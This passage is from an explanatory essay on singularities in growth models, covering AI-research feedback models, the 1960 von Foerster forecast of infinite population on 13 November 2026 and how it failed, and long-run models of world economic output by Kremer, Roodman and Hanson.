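- The gains from all the rounds add up to infinity, so that *A* eventually passes every level. This is the boundlessness condition.

If the generation times have no finite sum, only finitely many rounds finish before any given date, so *A* has grown by only a finite amount by then. If the gains have a finite sum, *A* never passes that sum, however many rounds take place. If the generation times have a finite sum and the gains do not, infinitely many rounds finish before a certain date, and *A* passes every level before then.

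Ord's simplified version of an example from the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff meets both conditions. AI systems doing research take two years to double the speed of computers. They run on those computers, so they then work twice as fast and need one year for the next doubling, then six months, then three. The series 2 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … adds up to 4 years.

Solomonoff's own model, in *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985), was continuous and also included money. He assumed that the cost of computing halves every four years while people do the research, and every two years once an equally large community of artificial researchers has joined them. Growth then depends on how much artificial research capacity a year's spending would buy at the starting price. If it would buy as much as the whole human community of computer scientists, the model reaches infinity after 4.6 years. If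 it would buy a tenth as much, this takes 11.1 years, and if a hundredth, 21.5 years. Cutting spending by a factor of 100 therefore makes the wait less than five times as long. Solomonoff remarked that such infinities in science usually mean the equations are breaking down, and he claimed only a growth factor of at least 100.

In Ord's theorem, the size of each gain matters surprisingly little. He compares two extreme processes. In one, generation times shrink as 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of the round, and each round multiplies *A* by 2 to the power *A*. The sum of 1/*n* is infinite, so there is no singularity. In the other, generation times shrink slightly faster, as 1/*n* to the power 1.01, and round *n* adds only 1/*n* to *A*, yet *A* reaches infinity in finite time.

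If both processes start at *A* = 1, then after four rounds and about two units of time the one without a singularity has reached a number with 620 digits, while the singular one is at about 3. The singular process becomes infinite just after time 100, but one unit of time before that it has still only reached about 460. So whether growth is singular is a poor guide to how dramatic it will be at any size or date that people care about.

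Ord thinks it highly unlikely that anyone can bring generation times arbitrarily close to zero. Designing a successor to the most advanced chip-making machines takes decades, and designing a better way to train a model takes months. AI can rewrite the software around a model in seconds, but he expects that kind of improvement to run out quickly if nothing else changes. If the generation times in Solomonoff's example can't fall below three months, they become 2, 1, 0.5, 0.25, 0.25 years and so on. In year 4, when the original example reaches its singularity, computers are instead 32 times as fast as at the start. After that they double every three months.

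That is exponential growth again, but much faster. Ord considers a sequence like this quite plausible: exponential growth at human speed, then superexponential growth while generation times fall, then exponential growth at machine speed, then a plateau. Large effects don't require the superexponential phase. If AI made research ten times faster and changed nothing else, each year would bring a decade of progress.

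Ord also models the generation time as a delay in a continuous equation, and again finds that a fixed delay rules out a singularity. But this result requires a minimum delay, and a fixed average delay is not enough, which slightly weakens the case against a singularity. *Criteria for memory-induced blow-up in distributed delay differential equations* (Ichida, 2026) studies growth that depends on a fading memory of all past values, with recent values counting for more. Even if the average age of the remembered values stays constant, the quantity becomes infinite at a finite date whenever its rate of increase is proportional to the remembered amount raised to a power above 1, because some of the feedback is always almost immediate. AI development has fast and slow loops running side by side, so a long average generation time would not by itself rule out a singularity. Much of the case against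 one then depends on Ord's view that the fast loops run out of improvements by themselves, which is an empirical claim and might be wrong.

### The exponent in models of automated research

Where would a value of *r* come from in practice? Recent models of AI research start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995 for the growth of ideas:

d*A*/d*t* = δ *L*^λ *A*^(1−β)

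*A* is the level of technology, *L* is the number of researchers, and δ is how productive each of them is. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, allows for researchers duplicating one another's work. If λ is 0.6, twice as many researchers achieve only about 1.5 times as much. The exponent β, which is above 0, allows for ideas becoming harder to find. If β is 0.4, each doubling of *A* lowers the growth rate that the same researchers can achieve by about a quarter.

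With a fixed number of researchers, *A* has an exponent of 1 − β, which is below 1, so growth is slower than exponential. Automation changes this. Let *A* be the efficiency of AI software and *C* the computing power available for research. If AI does all the research, the number of researchers is in effect *C* × *A*, because software that is twice as efficient lets twice as many AI researchers run on the same machines. Substituting *CA* for *L* gives

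d*A*/d*t* = δ *C*^λ *A*^(1+λ−β)

so that *r* = 1 + λ − β. If computing power stays constant, growth has a singularity when λ is greater than β. In the example, *r* is 1 + 0.6 − 0.4 = 1.2. Each doubling of efficiency supplies enough extra research to outweigh the greater difficulty, and the growth rate rises by about 15 per cent. If β were 0.8, *r* would be 0.8 and the growth rate would fall by about 13 per cent with each doubling.

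The two exponents are hard to measure separately, but past growth rates can indicate which is larger. While people did the research, steady growth required the added researchers to exactly offset the rising difficulty, so λ times the growth rate of researchers equalled β times the growth rate of efficiency. If efficiency grew faster than the number of researchers, λ must be greater than β. Epoch AI, a research group, calls this the conventional way to judge whether the feedback loop would explode. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* applies it and finds that AI software is probably improving faster than research effort is growing, which points to an *r* above 1.

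The shortcut gives only the ratio of λ to β, but the date depends on the difference between them. Suppose the number of researchers grew by 20 per cent a year and efficiency by 30 per cent, making the ratio 1.5. Both λ = 0.6 with β = 0.4 and λ = 0.06 with β = 0.04 fit that ratio. If efficiency is growing at 50 per cent a year when AI takes over, the singularity is 10 years away with the first pair and 100 years away with the second. The inference also depends on AI researchers duplicating one another's work about as much as people do, which can't be tested using records of human research.

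*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) extends this kind of model to several sectors that benefit from one another's research, and adds an economic loop in which higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes superexponential if the two kinds of feedback together outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas. In the paper's simulation, automating all software research and 5 per cent of the work in other sectors leads to a singularity within six years.

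Ord has two reservations about such models. First, they describe only more AI labour of the same quality, which may make them too cautious, since AI could also improve its own intelligence. Second, they let improvements compound continuously, which makes a singularity too easy to reach. A training cycle of several months is significant in a six-year forecast. The model may still be right that growth would speed up sharply, which is what matters for planning ahead.

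### Infinities that come from the measure

A quantity can reach infinity without anything strange happening. Suppose a machine fails at 10 per cent of its tasks, and engineers reduce that failure rate by one percentage point a month. The average number of tasks between failures starts at 10, reaches 20 after five months and 100 after nine, and becomes infinite after ten, when the machine stops failing. This average follows the *r* = 2 curve exactly.

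Ord borrows a distinction from physics. In 1916 Karl Schwarzschild published a mathematical description of a black hole with a singularity at its event horizon. Physicists took decades to establish that this was a coordinate singularity, an artefact of how the equations measured position that a better choice of coordinates removes. The singularity at the centre is essential, meaning that no choice of coordinates removes it. In Ord's example, mean time between failures becomes infinite at perfect reliability, which is a coordinate singularity. METR's time horizon for AI may be somewhat similar, since an infinite value would mean perfect reliability on the kinds of task in the test, not unlimited intelligence.

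Taking the logarithm of a quantity does not remove a singularity, because if *A* becomes infinite, its logarithm does too, on the same date. People who disagree about whether to use a logarithmic scale can therefore still agree about whether growth is singular, though they may disagree about whether it is exponential. Chess programs, for example, have improved roughly linearly in Elo points, the usual rating for players, but Elo is the logarithm of a more basic measure of strength, on which the improvement is exponential. A singularity disappears only when the new scale has a maximum, as a percentage of correct answers does. Before worrying that a quantity will become infinite, it helps to check whether it has a natural scale of this kind.

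### What follows from a divergence

When the infinity is not a product of the measure used, the divergence argument applies, and the equation must fail before *t*\*. Some economists have gone further and rejected such equations from the start. Sandberg quotes a paper on the growth of knowledge that sets two rules: knowledge can never become infinite in finite time, and it can never have been zero at any finite past date. Any *r* above 1 breaks the first rule and any *r* below 1 breaks the second, so the rules allow only exactly exponential growth. That seems a reason to doubt them, and Sandberg replies that there is no need to assume a very simplified model holds for all time.

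Johansen and Sornette interpret their date of 2052 as the sign of a change of regime. Bellina and colleagues conclude instead that the singular date has practically nothing to do with when growth will slow. Real growth slows when it meets some limit, such as a shortage of resources, and the simple growth equations contain no limits.

Each side is right about a different kind of ending. Adding a ceiling *K* to the *r* = 2 example makes the yearly increase 0.01*A*²(1 − *A*/*K*). If *K* is 10, *A* reaches half the ceiling in year 102. If *K* is 1,000, it does so in the middle of year 100, and if *K* is a million, at the start of year 100. Hyperbolic growth is so steep near the end that it reaches almost any ceiling at about the same time. When growth ends at a ceiling, the date at which the original curve reaches infinity is therefore a good forecast of when growth will stop, although it can't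 be used to predict how high *A* will get.

Suppose instead that something caps the growth rate at 4 per cent, as a minimum generation time might. *A* leaves the hyperbola in year 75, when it is only 4, and grows exponentially from then on. At the singular date, 25 years after the break, *A* is about 11 and still growing at 4 per cent. Johansen and Sornette give an equation in which the growth rate becomes infinite while the quantity is still less than three times its starting size, so a divergence does not guarantee that the quantity will become enormous first.

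More data from the same range cannot settle whether growth is singular. The integral for *t*\* runs over every size up to infinity, and we have observed only a small part of that range. If *f*(*A*) is 0.01*A*² at every size observed so far, the data fit perfectly with *f*(*A*) keeping that form, so that *A* reaches infinity at a finite date, but also with *f*(*A*) becoming proportional to *A* just above the largest observed size, so that *A* stays finite at every date.

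The same problem arises when the record looks exponential. Kendiukhov (2020), in *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement*, assumes that human designers are 100 times as capable as current AI and that AI capability (*A*) doubles every 18 months. AI catches up in ten years and takes over the design work. Growth then follows *A*², and capability becomes infinite 2.2 years later. But if the growth rate depends on the logarithm of the designer's ability, capability never becomes infinite. Both versions produce identical data for the first ten years, because people do the design work throughout that period and their ability does not change. The record therefore contains no information about what a more able designer would achieve.

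In reality, computers would take over from people gradually, which should give some warning. In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, Moravec (1999) assumes that people add to knowledge at a steady pace, that computers add to it in proportion to their speed, and that every addition to knowledge multiplies that speed. At first, speed grows almost exponentially. Four of the original doubling times before the singularity, it is only 7 per cent above the exponential trend. One doubling time before, when computers contribute exactly as much as people, it is twice the trend. With a doubling time of two years, a forecaster would have to detect a 7 per cent excess in noisy data to get eight years' warning. Moravec thought the multiplying assumption too optimistic, but found that much weaker assumptions still produced a singularity.

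Ord treats an *r* above 1 over some range as limited evidence for an explosion, and an *r* below 1 as limited evidence against it. He would also look at how *r* is changing, and at how quickly and how far generation times can fall. He therefore suggests that governments might require leading AI companies to report how long a full training cycle currently takes. If those cycles stopped getting shorter at three months, forecasters would have good grounds to expect fast exponential growth instead of a singularity, even if the capability curve still fitted a hyperbola.

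## The 1960 forecast of infinite population on 13 November 2026

A famous hyperbola describing the number of people on Earth reached its singularity on 13 November 2026, but the population did not become infinite. A month earlier, Popular Science's *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (2026) put the population at around 8.3 billion.

The date comes from *Doomsday*, an article in *Science* by von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), which fitted a curve to two thousand years of population estimates and calculated when the curve would reach infinity. 13 November was the birthday of Heinz von Foerster, a physicist at the University of Illinois and a leader in cybernetics, the study of how systems regulate themselves. The fit left an uncertainty of several years, so the exact day was mostly a joke. The curve was more serious, because for much of the next thirty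 years it tracked world population better than most demographers' projections did. Unlike most forecasts of a singularity, this one has run its full term, so it can be checked against events.

### Why more people might mean faster growth

Biologists usually assume that crowding slows growth. Fruit flies in a milk bottle compete for food, for example, so their numbers follow a logistic curve. Von Foerster and colleagues argued that a species that communicates could escape this. People can form coalitions, until humanity as a whole is in effect one player in a game against nature. A larger coalition might protect its members better and raise their living standards. The paper therefore assumed that the growth rate, meaning births minus deaths per person, increases with the population *N*:

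growth rate = *a* *N*^(1/*k*)

The constants *a* and *k* had to come from the data. A *k* of 1 gives the simplest kind of hyperbolic growth. The economist Michael Kremer later extended the idea to economic growth. The paper contained no measurements of cooperation, only a few remarks about cities and mass communication. The test was whether the resulting curve matched the population record.

For that record, the three researchers collected 24 estimates from encyclopaedias, almanacs and demographic studies, covering the time of Christ to 1958. They discarded figures that seemed to be copies of one another. The best fit was

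*N* = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − *t*)^0.99

where *t* is the year. The error on the date was 5.5 years, and the estimates typically differed from the curve by about 7 per cent.

That error of 5.5 years assumes that the equation has the right form and will continue to hold. It also looks too small for a fit with two other adjustable constants. *End of the world in 2026?*, a web page with an interactive version of the model, suggests trying a date around 2100 with an exponent of 1.17. This also fits reasonably well, because a later date and a larger exponent largely cancel out over the historical range. Johansen and Sornette found the same trade-off with data up to 2000. According to *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (Yakovenko, 2025), they tried singular dates of 2030, 2040 and 2050 and got exponents of 0.88, 1.01 and 1.14.

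### Charlemagne, Elizabeth and Napoleon

Von Foerster and colleagues defended their doomsday date by calculating how closely earlier rulers could have predicted it, using the same equation and the population evidence of their own times. Charlemagne could have come within 300 years, Elizabeth I within 110 and Napoleon within 30.

The forecasts improve mostly because each later one is made closer to the predicted date. Charlemagne lived about 1,200 years before 2026, Elizabeth about 430 and Napoleon about 220, so their errors were roughly a quarter, a quarter and a seventh of the time remaining.

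The three rulers would have agreed only with another forecast, since in 1960 doomsday was the output of a fit and nobody had observed it. If fits to the data up to 800, 1600 and 1800 all give roughly the same date as a fit to the data up to 1958, then population stayed near one curve until 1958. That is evidence about the past, but it cannot show that population would stay on the curve after 1958. The rulers' forecasts also rely on an equation that was chosen after the whole record was known.

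Other observers would have done much worse. The economist Javier Birchenall returned to the forecast in *Science* in October 2026. Nautilus' *In 1960, Mathematicians Predicted that Earth’s Population Would Reach Infinity* (2026) quotes his example that someone in 200 BCE who extrapolated Neolithic growth would have expected today's population by the year 1000.

Even Elizabeth's success depends on the population figures available in 1960. Yakovenko, a physicist, used newer estimates going back to 10,000 BCE and found that population followed a much slower curve until about 1700, with a singularity in 3130. On that curve, Elizabeth would have missed 2026 by about 1,100 years instead of 110. The two curves roughly agree for 1700, but for 1191 the 1960 equation gives about 230 million people and Yakovenko's gives 390 million. On the newer estimates, then, the 1960 hyperbola fits only about three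 centuries well, though it was impressive because it seemed to fit two millennia.

The paper also stressed that reaching doomsday required extrapolating only 4 per cent beyond the last observation, since it added 69 years to 1,958. The extrapolation is much larger when measured in doublings. On the fitted curve, population doubled fewer than five times between the year 0 and 1958, and it would have had to double infinitely many times in the next 69 years.

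Extrapolating backwards was even less successful. The equation puts the first human about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe began. Von Foerster and colleagues explained that the assumption of communication loses its meaning in the distant past. That is sensible, but it implies that the curve holds only while its mechanism does, which is just as true of the future.

### How the total hid the slowdown

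The table compares the equation with rounded United Nations estimates, in billions of people.

| Year | Equation | UN estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.9 |

For the first thirty years, the equation's predictions were too low. The mathematician James Serrin checked it in a 1975 article in *Science*, "Is Doomsday on Target?". Blu Radio's *El estudio científico de 1960 que revela la fecha exacta* (2026) gives the predicted population as 3.65 billion and the observed population as 3.97 billion, a figure the UN has since revised upwards. Umpleby's *Papers on World Population* lists Serrin's article and his own 1987 article, "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". Most demographers' projections were even lower than the equation's. According to Birchenall, conventional projections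 repeatedly underestimated growth in the 1960s and 1970s, and the equation was consistently more accurate.

The growth rate peaked in 1963 at about 2.3 per cent a year, according to International Business Times UK's *End of the World Prediction*. It then fell while the population kept rising, whereas the paper had assumed that the two would rise together. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Popular Science that von Foerster "got the picture right just as that picture ceased to be right". The population fell behind the paper's curve around 1993, as the historian Alan MacEachern recounts in SciTechDaily's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026).

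The forecast looked good for so long after that because the population had built up a lead over the curve that took decades to disappear. In 1963 it was already above the curve and growing by 2.3 per cent a year, faster than the 1.6 per cent the equation implied. Between 1974 and 1987, when the population rose from four billion to five, it grew by an average of 1.7 per cent a year, while the equation required 2.1 per cent. Its lead therefore shrank throughout those years, but it was still ahead in 1987.

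The failure is clearer in the doubling times. The population reached two billion in 1927, four billion in 1974 and eight billion in 2022, so the two doublings took 47 and 48 years. The equation implies that the first should have taken 50 years, which is close, but that the second should have taken only 27, with the population reaching eight billion around 2001.

A total adds up all past growth, so it responds slowly when growth changes. Plotting the growth rate against the size of the quantity is therefore a better test of whether a hyperbola still holds, because a hyperbola is defined by that relationship. People still confuse the two measures. On the predicted doomsday, Czech broadcaster ČT24's *V pátek skončí svět, spočítali v 60. letech vědci v Science* (2026) dated the slowdown in the growth rate to 1993, thirty years late. UA.News' *November 13 marked the date of humanity’s collapse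 predicted by von Foerster* (2026) called the model exponential, but exponential growth would not have produced a doomsday.

### Births, deaths and the demographic transition

Population can grow faster because people have more children or because fewer people die. The equation combines the two, which causes most of its problems. The economic demographer Dean Spears told Popular Science that growth accelerated mainly because sanitation, better nutrition and an understanding of germs kept more children alive.

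Suppose a society has 40 births and 38 deaths a year for every 1,000 people, so its population grows by 0.2 per cent a year. If deaths fall to 15 and births stay the same, it grows by 2.5 per cent, more than ten times as fast. Falling deaths can't raise growth above 4 per cent, the rate if nobody died, but the equation gives a higher rate than that from about 2002 onwards. If births later fall to 15 as well, the population stops growing.

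Demographers call this sequence, in which deaths fall first and births follow, the demographic transition. It ended three centuries of hyperbolic growth without a jump in the population. The change was clearest in the growth rate, which few people outside demography were watching.

Dalkhat Ediev, a demographer at the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis, defends part of the original idea in Tiroler Tageszeitung's *Warum am 13. November 2026 die Welt doch nicht untergeht*. He thinks the good fit may reflect a real feedback loop, in which larger populations produced more knowledge and knowledge helped more people survive. Once child mortality was low, more knowledge could no longer raise growth in the same way. Ediev adds that people almost everywhere now say they want about two children. On this account, the paper identified a real cause of past growth but wrongly assumed that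 its effect would keep increasing.

Some of the demographers who wrote to *Science* at the time called the forecast "ridiculous" and "manifestly absurd". The Week's *Why scientists in 1960s predicted world would end on Friday* (2026) reports that one of the demographers' objections was that a population cannot double in less than the nine months of a pregnancy. That is true, but the limit is very weak, because the equation's doubling time does not fall below nine months until 2025, when the predicted population is already about 120 billion. The objection proves that the curve must fail eventually, which the prediction of an infinite population had already proved, but it gives no reason to expect failure at three or four billion.

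Spears says specialists already understood that falling mortality was behind the growth, and that this gave them no reason to expect endless acceleration. Their explanation was better, but the outsiders' forecasts were mostly more accurate for three decades. A smooth curve can beat a causal model over short periods if the model's users misjudge how fast its inputs will change, as demographers seem to have done in the 1960s. Over longer periods, the limits on those inputs matter more.

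### A projection or a forecast?

In 1962 Harold Dorn wrote in *Science* that the forecast would be shown to be unreliable in record time. That April, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot published a reply to critics under the title "'Projections' versus 'Forecasts' in Human Population Studies".

A projection is a calculation of what follows if certain assumptions hold, while a forecast includes the claim that they will hold. A bank that shows a saver what £1,000 would become after thirty years at 5 per cent is making a projection. If it tells the saver to expect that sum, it is making a forecast. A fall in interest rates could make the forecast wrong, but the projection would still be correct unless the bank had miscalculated.

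The subtitle of *Doomsday* projects that population will approach infinity on 13 November 2026 *if* it grows as it has for two millennia. Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* (1960) also read it as a projection, reporting that von Foerster did not really believe in an infinite population and wanted to show that accelerating growth leads to trouble. On this reading, the population figures for 2026 do not refute the paper.

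But the text goes further than the subtitle by making forecasts. It claims that "we can predict doomsday within approximately 10 years" and expresses considerable confidence that technology will keep up with the population for at least three more generations. The doomsday forecast failed, but the technology forecast has done fairly well so far, certainly better than the biologist Paul Ehrlich's 1968 prediction that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the following two decades.

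Professional demographers use the same distinction to protect themselves. They call their figures projections and leave users to decide whether to rely on them. But people consult population projections to learn what will happen, and a projection helps with that only if its assumptions are likely to hold. Anyone who publishes a projection should therefore still say how likely its assumptions are to hold.

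### Did the warning defeat itself?

A forecast is self-defeating if people act on it in a way that makes it false. Von Foerster and colleagues wanted people to act. They proposed a "peoplo-stat", which would hold the population steady as a thermostat holds a temperature, and calculated that this would require roughly halving the birth rate. The world's birth rate is now slightly less than half its 1960 level. MacEachern writes that the world "began to do" what the paper recommended.

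The paper reached people with influence. A chemical industry witness cited it to a Canadian parliamentary committee in 1963 as a reason to use pesticides, and it came up in a US Supreme Court abortion case in 1971. But the warning could have helped prevent what it forecast only if people had fewer children because of it, and the evidence for that is poor. The growth rate peaked less than three years after publication. India's forced sterilisations (1975–1977) and China's one-child policy (1979) came more than a decade after the peak, and Spears thinks birth rates would probably have fallen anyway, because they were falling nearly everywhere.

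A letter in von Foerster's papers supports the same conclusion. MacEachern's *Dr. Doom and the Housewife* describes a woman in Nova Scotia who wrote to von Foerster in November 1960 after reading about the forecast in *Time*. She had two teenage daughters and was pregnant again in middle age. She argued that if women could have only the children they wanted, overpopulation would soon stop being a problem. One letter can't establish what millions of people wanted, but she plainly wanted a smaller family regardless of the forecast and lacked reliable contraception.

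Decades of alarm about population may well have helped contraception spread faster, but that would be the effect of a whole movement, and this paper's share would be very hard to work out. Forecasters whose predictions fail can always say that people listened to the warning. To make that excuse testable, they would need to say in advance what should happen in places where the warning has no effect, and then look at those places.

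### Does the slowdown count as the predicted break?

The paper can also be defended as a forecast of some fundamental change, which did come. According to Futility Closet's *No Vacancy* (2007), von Foerster's point was that the doubling time was heading for zero in 2026, so such a change had to be coming.

This is the divergence argument, and critics are right that, stated this loosely, it is unfalsifiable. A famine, a nuclear war, a plague, the contraceptive pill or a gradual levelling-off would each have confirmed it. It excludes only an infinite population, which could be ruled out without the 24 population estimates.

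A testable version would have to include a claim about when the break comes, how large the population is by then, or which way growth turns. The singular date was a poor guide to timing. The growth rate peaked 63 years before it, and the UN expects the population to peak in the mid-2080s, almost 60 years after it. As in the earlier example of a capped growth rate, the population left the hyperbola long before the singularity because it reached a limit on how fast it could grow, not on its size.

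The equation also put no limit on how many people there would be before the break, so it could not predict the population's size at that point. As for the direction of the break, the paper expressed hope for a deliberate slowdown but warned that without one our descendants would be "squeezed to death". Someone who predicted in 1960 that smaller families would slow growth within decades would deserve credit, but they would have based that prediction on a study of births and deaths rather than on the hyperbola.

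### A refit that predicts a peak in 2030

Yakovenko has tried to turn the singularity into a more specific forecast. He plots 1/*N*, which on a hyperbola falls in a straight line, and finds that the line for recent centuries reaches zero in 2030. After 2000 the data bend away from the line. To describe the bend, he replaces the time remaining with a quantity that never reaches zero:

*N* = *C* / √((2030 − *t*)² + 32²)

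Here *C* is 263 billion, and both *C* and the 32 years come from the fit. The curve is almost the same as the old hyperbola far from 2030, but near that year it levels off to a peak of about 8.2 billion people. It then falls as steeply as it rose, to 5.8 billion in 2062.

This forecast can fail, which is a clear improvement, and it probably will. The population is already around 8.3 billion and still growing. The formula also repeats the old mistake of matching the total while missing the growth rate. Its growth rate peaks in 1998 at about 1.6 per cent, whereas the real one peaked in 1963 at about 2.3 per cent. By 2062 it has the world shrinking by 1.6 per cent a year, twice Japan's current rate of natural decrease, which is 0.77 per cent. (Birchenall extrapolated Japan's rate to the whole planet as a joke and announced that the Earth would be empty on 5 May 3108. At a steady 0.77 per cent,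 about two million people would actually still be alive.)

The world's age structure is a reason to doubt a peak so soon. Past growth has left many young people, so births can exceed deaths for decades after families have shrunk to about two children. A curve fitted only to population totals contains no information about ages. The date of the peak is also not very stable. An earlier version of the fit, in Yakovenko (2024), *The Mathematics of Population Growth*, put it in 2026. Yakovenko also writes that a delay of a decade or two would not alter his main findings, so the forecast is considerably less risky than the 2030 date suggests.

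The decline after the peak comes almost entirely from the correction Yakovenko uses to keep the hyperbola finite. The Russian physicist Sergei Kapitza started from the same hyperbola but applied a similar correction to the yearly increase in population instead of the total, so in his version the population levels off and never falls. Yakovenko objects that Kapitza's curve puts the peak in the yearly increase at the singular date, when the actual peak came decades earlier. The criticism is fair, but it does not show that the population will fall as fast as it rose. Both curves look like the same hyperbola before the slowdown and predict very different populations after it. The UN instead works from births and deaths, and expects a peak of about 10.3 billion followed by a slight decline by 2100. Its forecast depends mainly on how many children people will choose to have, and the UN has already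 moved the expected peak earlier as birth rates fell.

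## What long-run economic history says about another acceleration

Smaller families ended the hyperbolic growth of population, but the world economy slowed much less because output per person kept rising. So forecasters who still suspected a singularity was coming turned from population to gross world product (GWP), the total value of the goods and services the world produces in a year. Nearly everyone agrees that GWP grew very slowly for thousands of years and grows much faster now. They disagree about whether growth accelerated smoothly, as on a hyperbola, or was roughly steady within a few long eras and jumped between them.

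### Smooth acceleration

Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, supplied an economic reason for the hyperbola. He assumed that each person has the same chance of inventing something and that everyone can use an invention once it exists. A population ten times as large then improves its technology ten times as fast. He also assumed that for most of history better technology produced more people, not richer ones. When a new crop raised incomes above subsistence, families grew until incomes fell back. Together these assumptions give

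population growth rate = *gP* / (1 − *α*)

where *P* is population, *g* is each person's research productivity, and *α* is the percentage by which output rises when 1 per cent more people work the same land. If *α* is two-thirds, a 1 per cent improvement in technology supports 3 per cent more people.

Kremer tested whether population grows faster when it is larger, using estimates going back a million years. Each additional billion people went with about half a percentage point more population growth a year. When he let growth depend on a power of population, the best-fitting exponent was between 0.9 and 1.4, depending on how he weighted the data and where he ended the sample, so growth was at least roughly proportional to population. He also found that among regions that had no contact before 1500, such as the Americas, Australia and Tasmania, those with larger populations had made faster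 technological progress. This is useful evidence that population was a cause of progress, although there were only a handful of such regions and they differed in many other ways. In the fuller version of Kremer's model, people eventually become rich enough to want fewer children and population growth slows, so he did not forecast a singularity.

Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, applied the idea to GWP and added chance. Roughly, his equation is

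growth rate = *sY*^*B* + *δ* + a random shock

where *Y* is GWP, *s* sets the pace and *δ* is a small constant loss as things wear out. The exponent *B* is the earlier *r* minus 1, so growth is exponential when *B* is 0 and proportional to size when *B* is 1. A shock also affects everything after it, because later growth depends on the level it leaves behind. Roodman ran simulated histories from 10,000 BCE. In his account for Open Philanthropy, the funder now called Coefficient Giving, one of twenty reached infinity by 3000 BCE and others had not done so by 5000 CE.

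For GWP from 10,000 BCE to 2019, Roodman estimated *B* at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. Each doubling of the economy therefore raised its growth rate by a little under half. Starting from 2019 output, the median simulated history reaches infinity in 2047, with a 95 per cent range of 16 years either way. The fitted model puts the probability of never reaching infinity at about 1 in 10⁶⁹, although Roodman had hoped that adding chance would make infinity possible but not inevitable. This probability is conditional on the model being right, and the chance that the model is wrong is vastly larger.

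He does not expect infinite output, but he argues that steady growth needs explaining at least as much as acceleration does. Suppose an economy has one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. Over a generation it doubles all four. Doubling the first three doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, to 4. The economy now has four times as much to reinvest, so in the next generation each input rises by 4 instead of 1, from 2 to 6, and output rises to 36. Output grew fourfold in the first generation and ninefold in the second. Textbook models avoid this acceleration by assuming that labour and technology grow at fixed rates, however rich the economy becomes.

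When Roodman let every input depend on output, his simulated economies exploded or decayed, and steady growth almost never occurred. When he added natural resources that production uses up, output exploded and then collapsed. He therefore reads the models' projections of infinite output as a sign that the world economy is unstable, which leaves open whether a break from the trend would be upward or downward.

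### What the model does with slow growth

On a hyperbola, the number of years left before infinity is 1 divided by the product of *B* and the current growth rate. With *B* at 0.55 and 28 years left, the economy should have been growing by about 6.5 per cent a year in 2019. But GWP doubled between 2000 and 2019, an average growth rate of less than 4 per cent a year.

In Roodman's model, that gap is bad luck. The shocks are independent, so a slow decade affects later growth only through the level of output. Every forecast therefore starts at the growth rate the fitted curve implies for an economy of that size, even if the real economy has been growing half as fast.

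Roodman checked whether the shocks looked independent. For each date, he fitted the model only to earlier data and compared actual output with the simulated range. Output was above the 90th percentile in 1820, 1870 and 1913, and low in all four observations since 1990. Runs like these suggest that fast and slow periods persist, which the model does not allow for. He concluded that nineteenth-century growth broke with the past and that recent growth has been slower and steadier than the earlier record implied.

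If we keep his exponent but start from the world's actual growth rate, the date at which GWP reaches infinity moves from 2047 to about 2069, or to about 2079 if growth is 3 per cent. Even those dates assume that growth starts to accelerate immediately. Growth since 2019 provides another rough check. To stay on a curve that reaches infinity in 2047, GWP would have had to rise by about 68 per cent between 2019 and 2026. Seven years at 3 per cent, roughly the current rate, add up to only 23 per cent.

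### A sequence of growth modes

On the other reading, growth is normally steady, with occasional accelerations. Hanson fitted world output as a combination of exponentials, each with its own doubling time. A fast-growing activity starts as a tiny part of the economy and has almost no effect on total output until it is large enough to dominate. Farming competed with hunting for land and labour, so in his fit it took over quite sharply. Industry and farming helped each other, so the transition to industry was much more gradual.

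The table gives the doubling times from the May 2000 version of his paper. He included the growth of animal brains as a possible earlier mode.

| Mode | Doubling time | Speed-up over the previous mode |
|---|---|---|
| Animal brain size | 34 million years | |
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 152 times |
| Farming | 909 years | 246 times |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 144 times |

Hanson estimated the next doubling time by assuming that the next speed-up would resemble one of these three. The industrial doubling time of 6.3 years is about 329 weeks, and dividing it by each speed-up gives a new doubling time of between 1.3 and 2.3 weeks.

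The estimate is much less well supported than the close agreement suggests. Hanson notes that brain size is not obviously comparable with economic output, and without it there are only two transitions. The hunting figure depends on two very uncertain population estimates for the period before 10,000 BCE. The world economy has never doubled in 6.3 years, which would require growth of nearly 12 per cent a year. The fitted curve implies that doubling time once the industrial transition is complete, but when Hanson wrote, doubling took about 15 years. Using 15 years, the industrial economy grew only about 61 times as fast as the farming economy, and the next doubling time becomes 3 weeks if the next speed-up matches the one from hunting to farming, or 13 weeks if it matches the one from farming to industry.

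The forecast also depends on the number of growth modes in the model. Hanson fitted a second model, a sum of four exponentials, with an average error of 1.8 per cent, compared with 1.7 per cent for his preferred model. The second model splits the industrial revolution into two transitions, first to a doubling time of 58 years and then to 15. The next doubling time could then be anything from 18 days to four years. Choosing between two models that fit almost equally well can therefore change the forecast from weeks to years.

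Hanson's estimates of when the next mode would arrive vary just as much. If industry lasts for as many doublings of world output as hunting or farming did, the next mode was due in 1976 or 1996. When he counted doublings of each mode's own contribution instead of the total, he got 2067 or 2075. When he refitted his preferred model to data up to 1900 only, industry's doubling time barely changed, but the date at which industry became dominant moved from 2020 to 2060. He concluded that the timing was less reliable than the growth rate.

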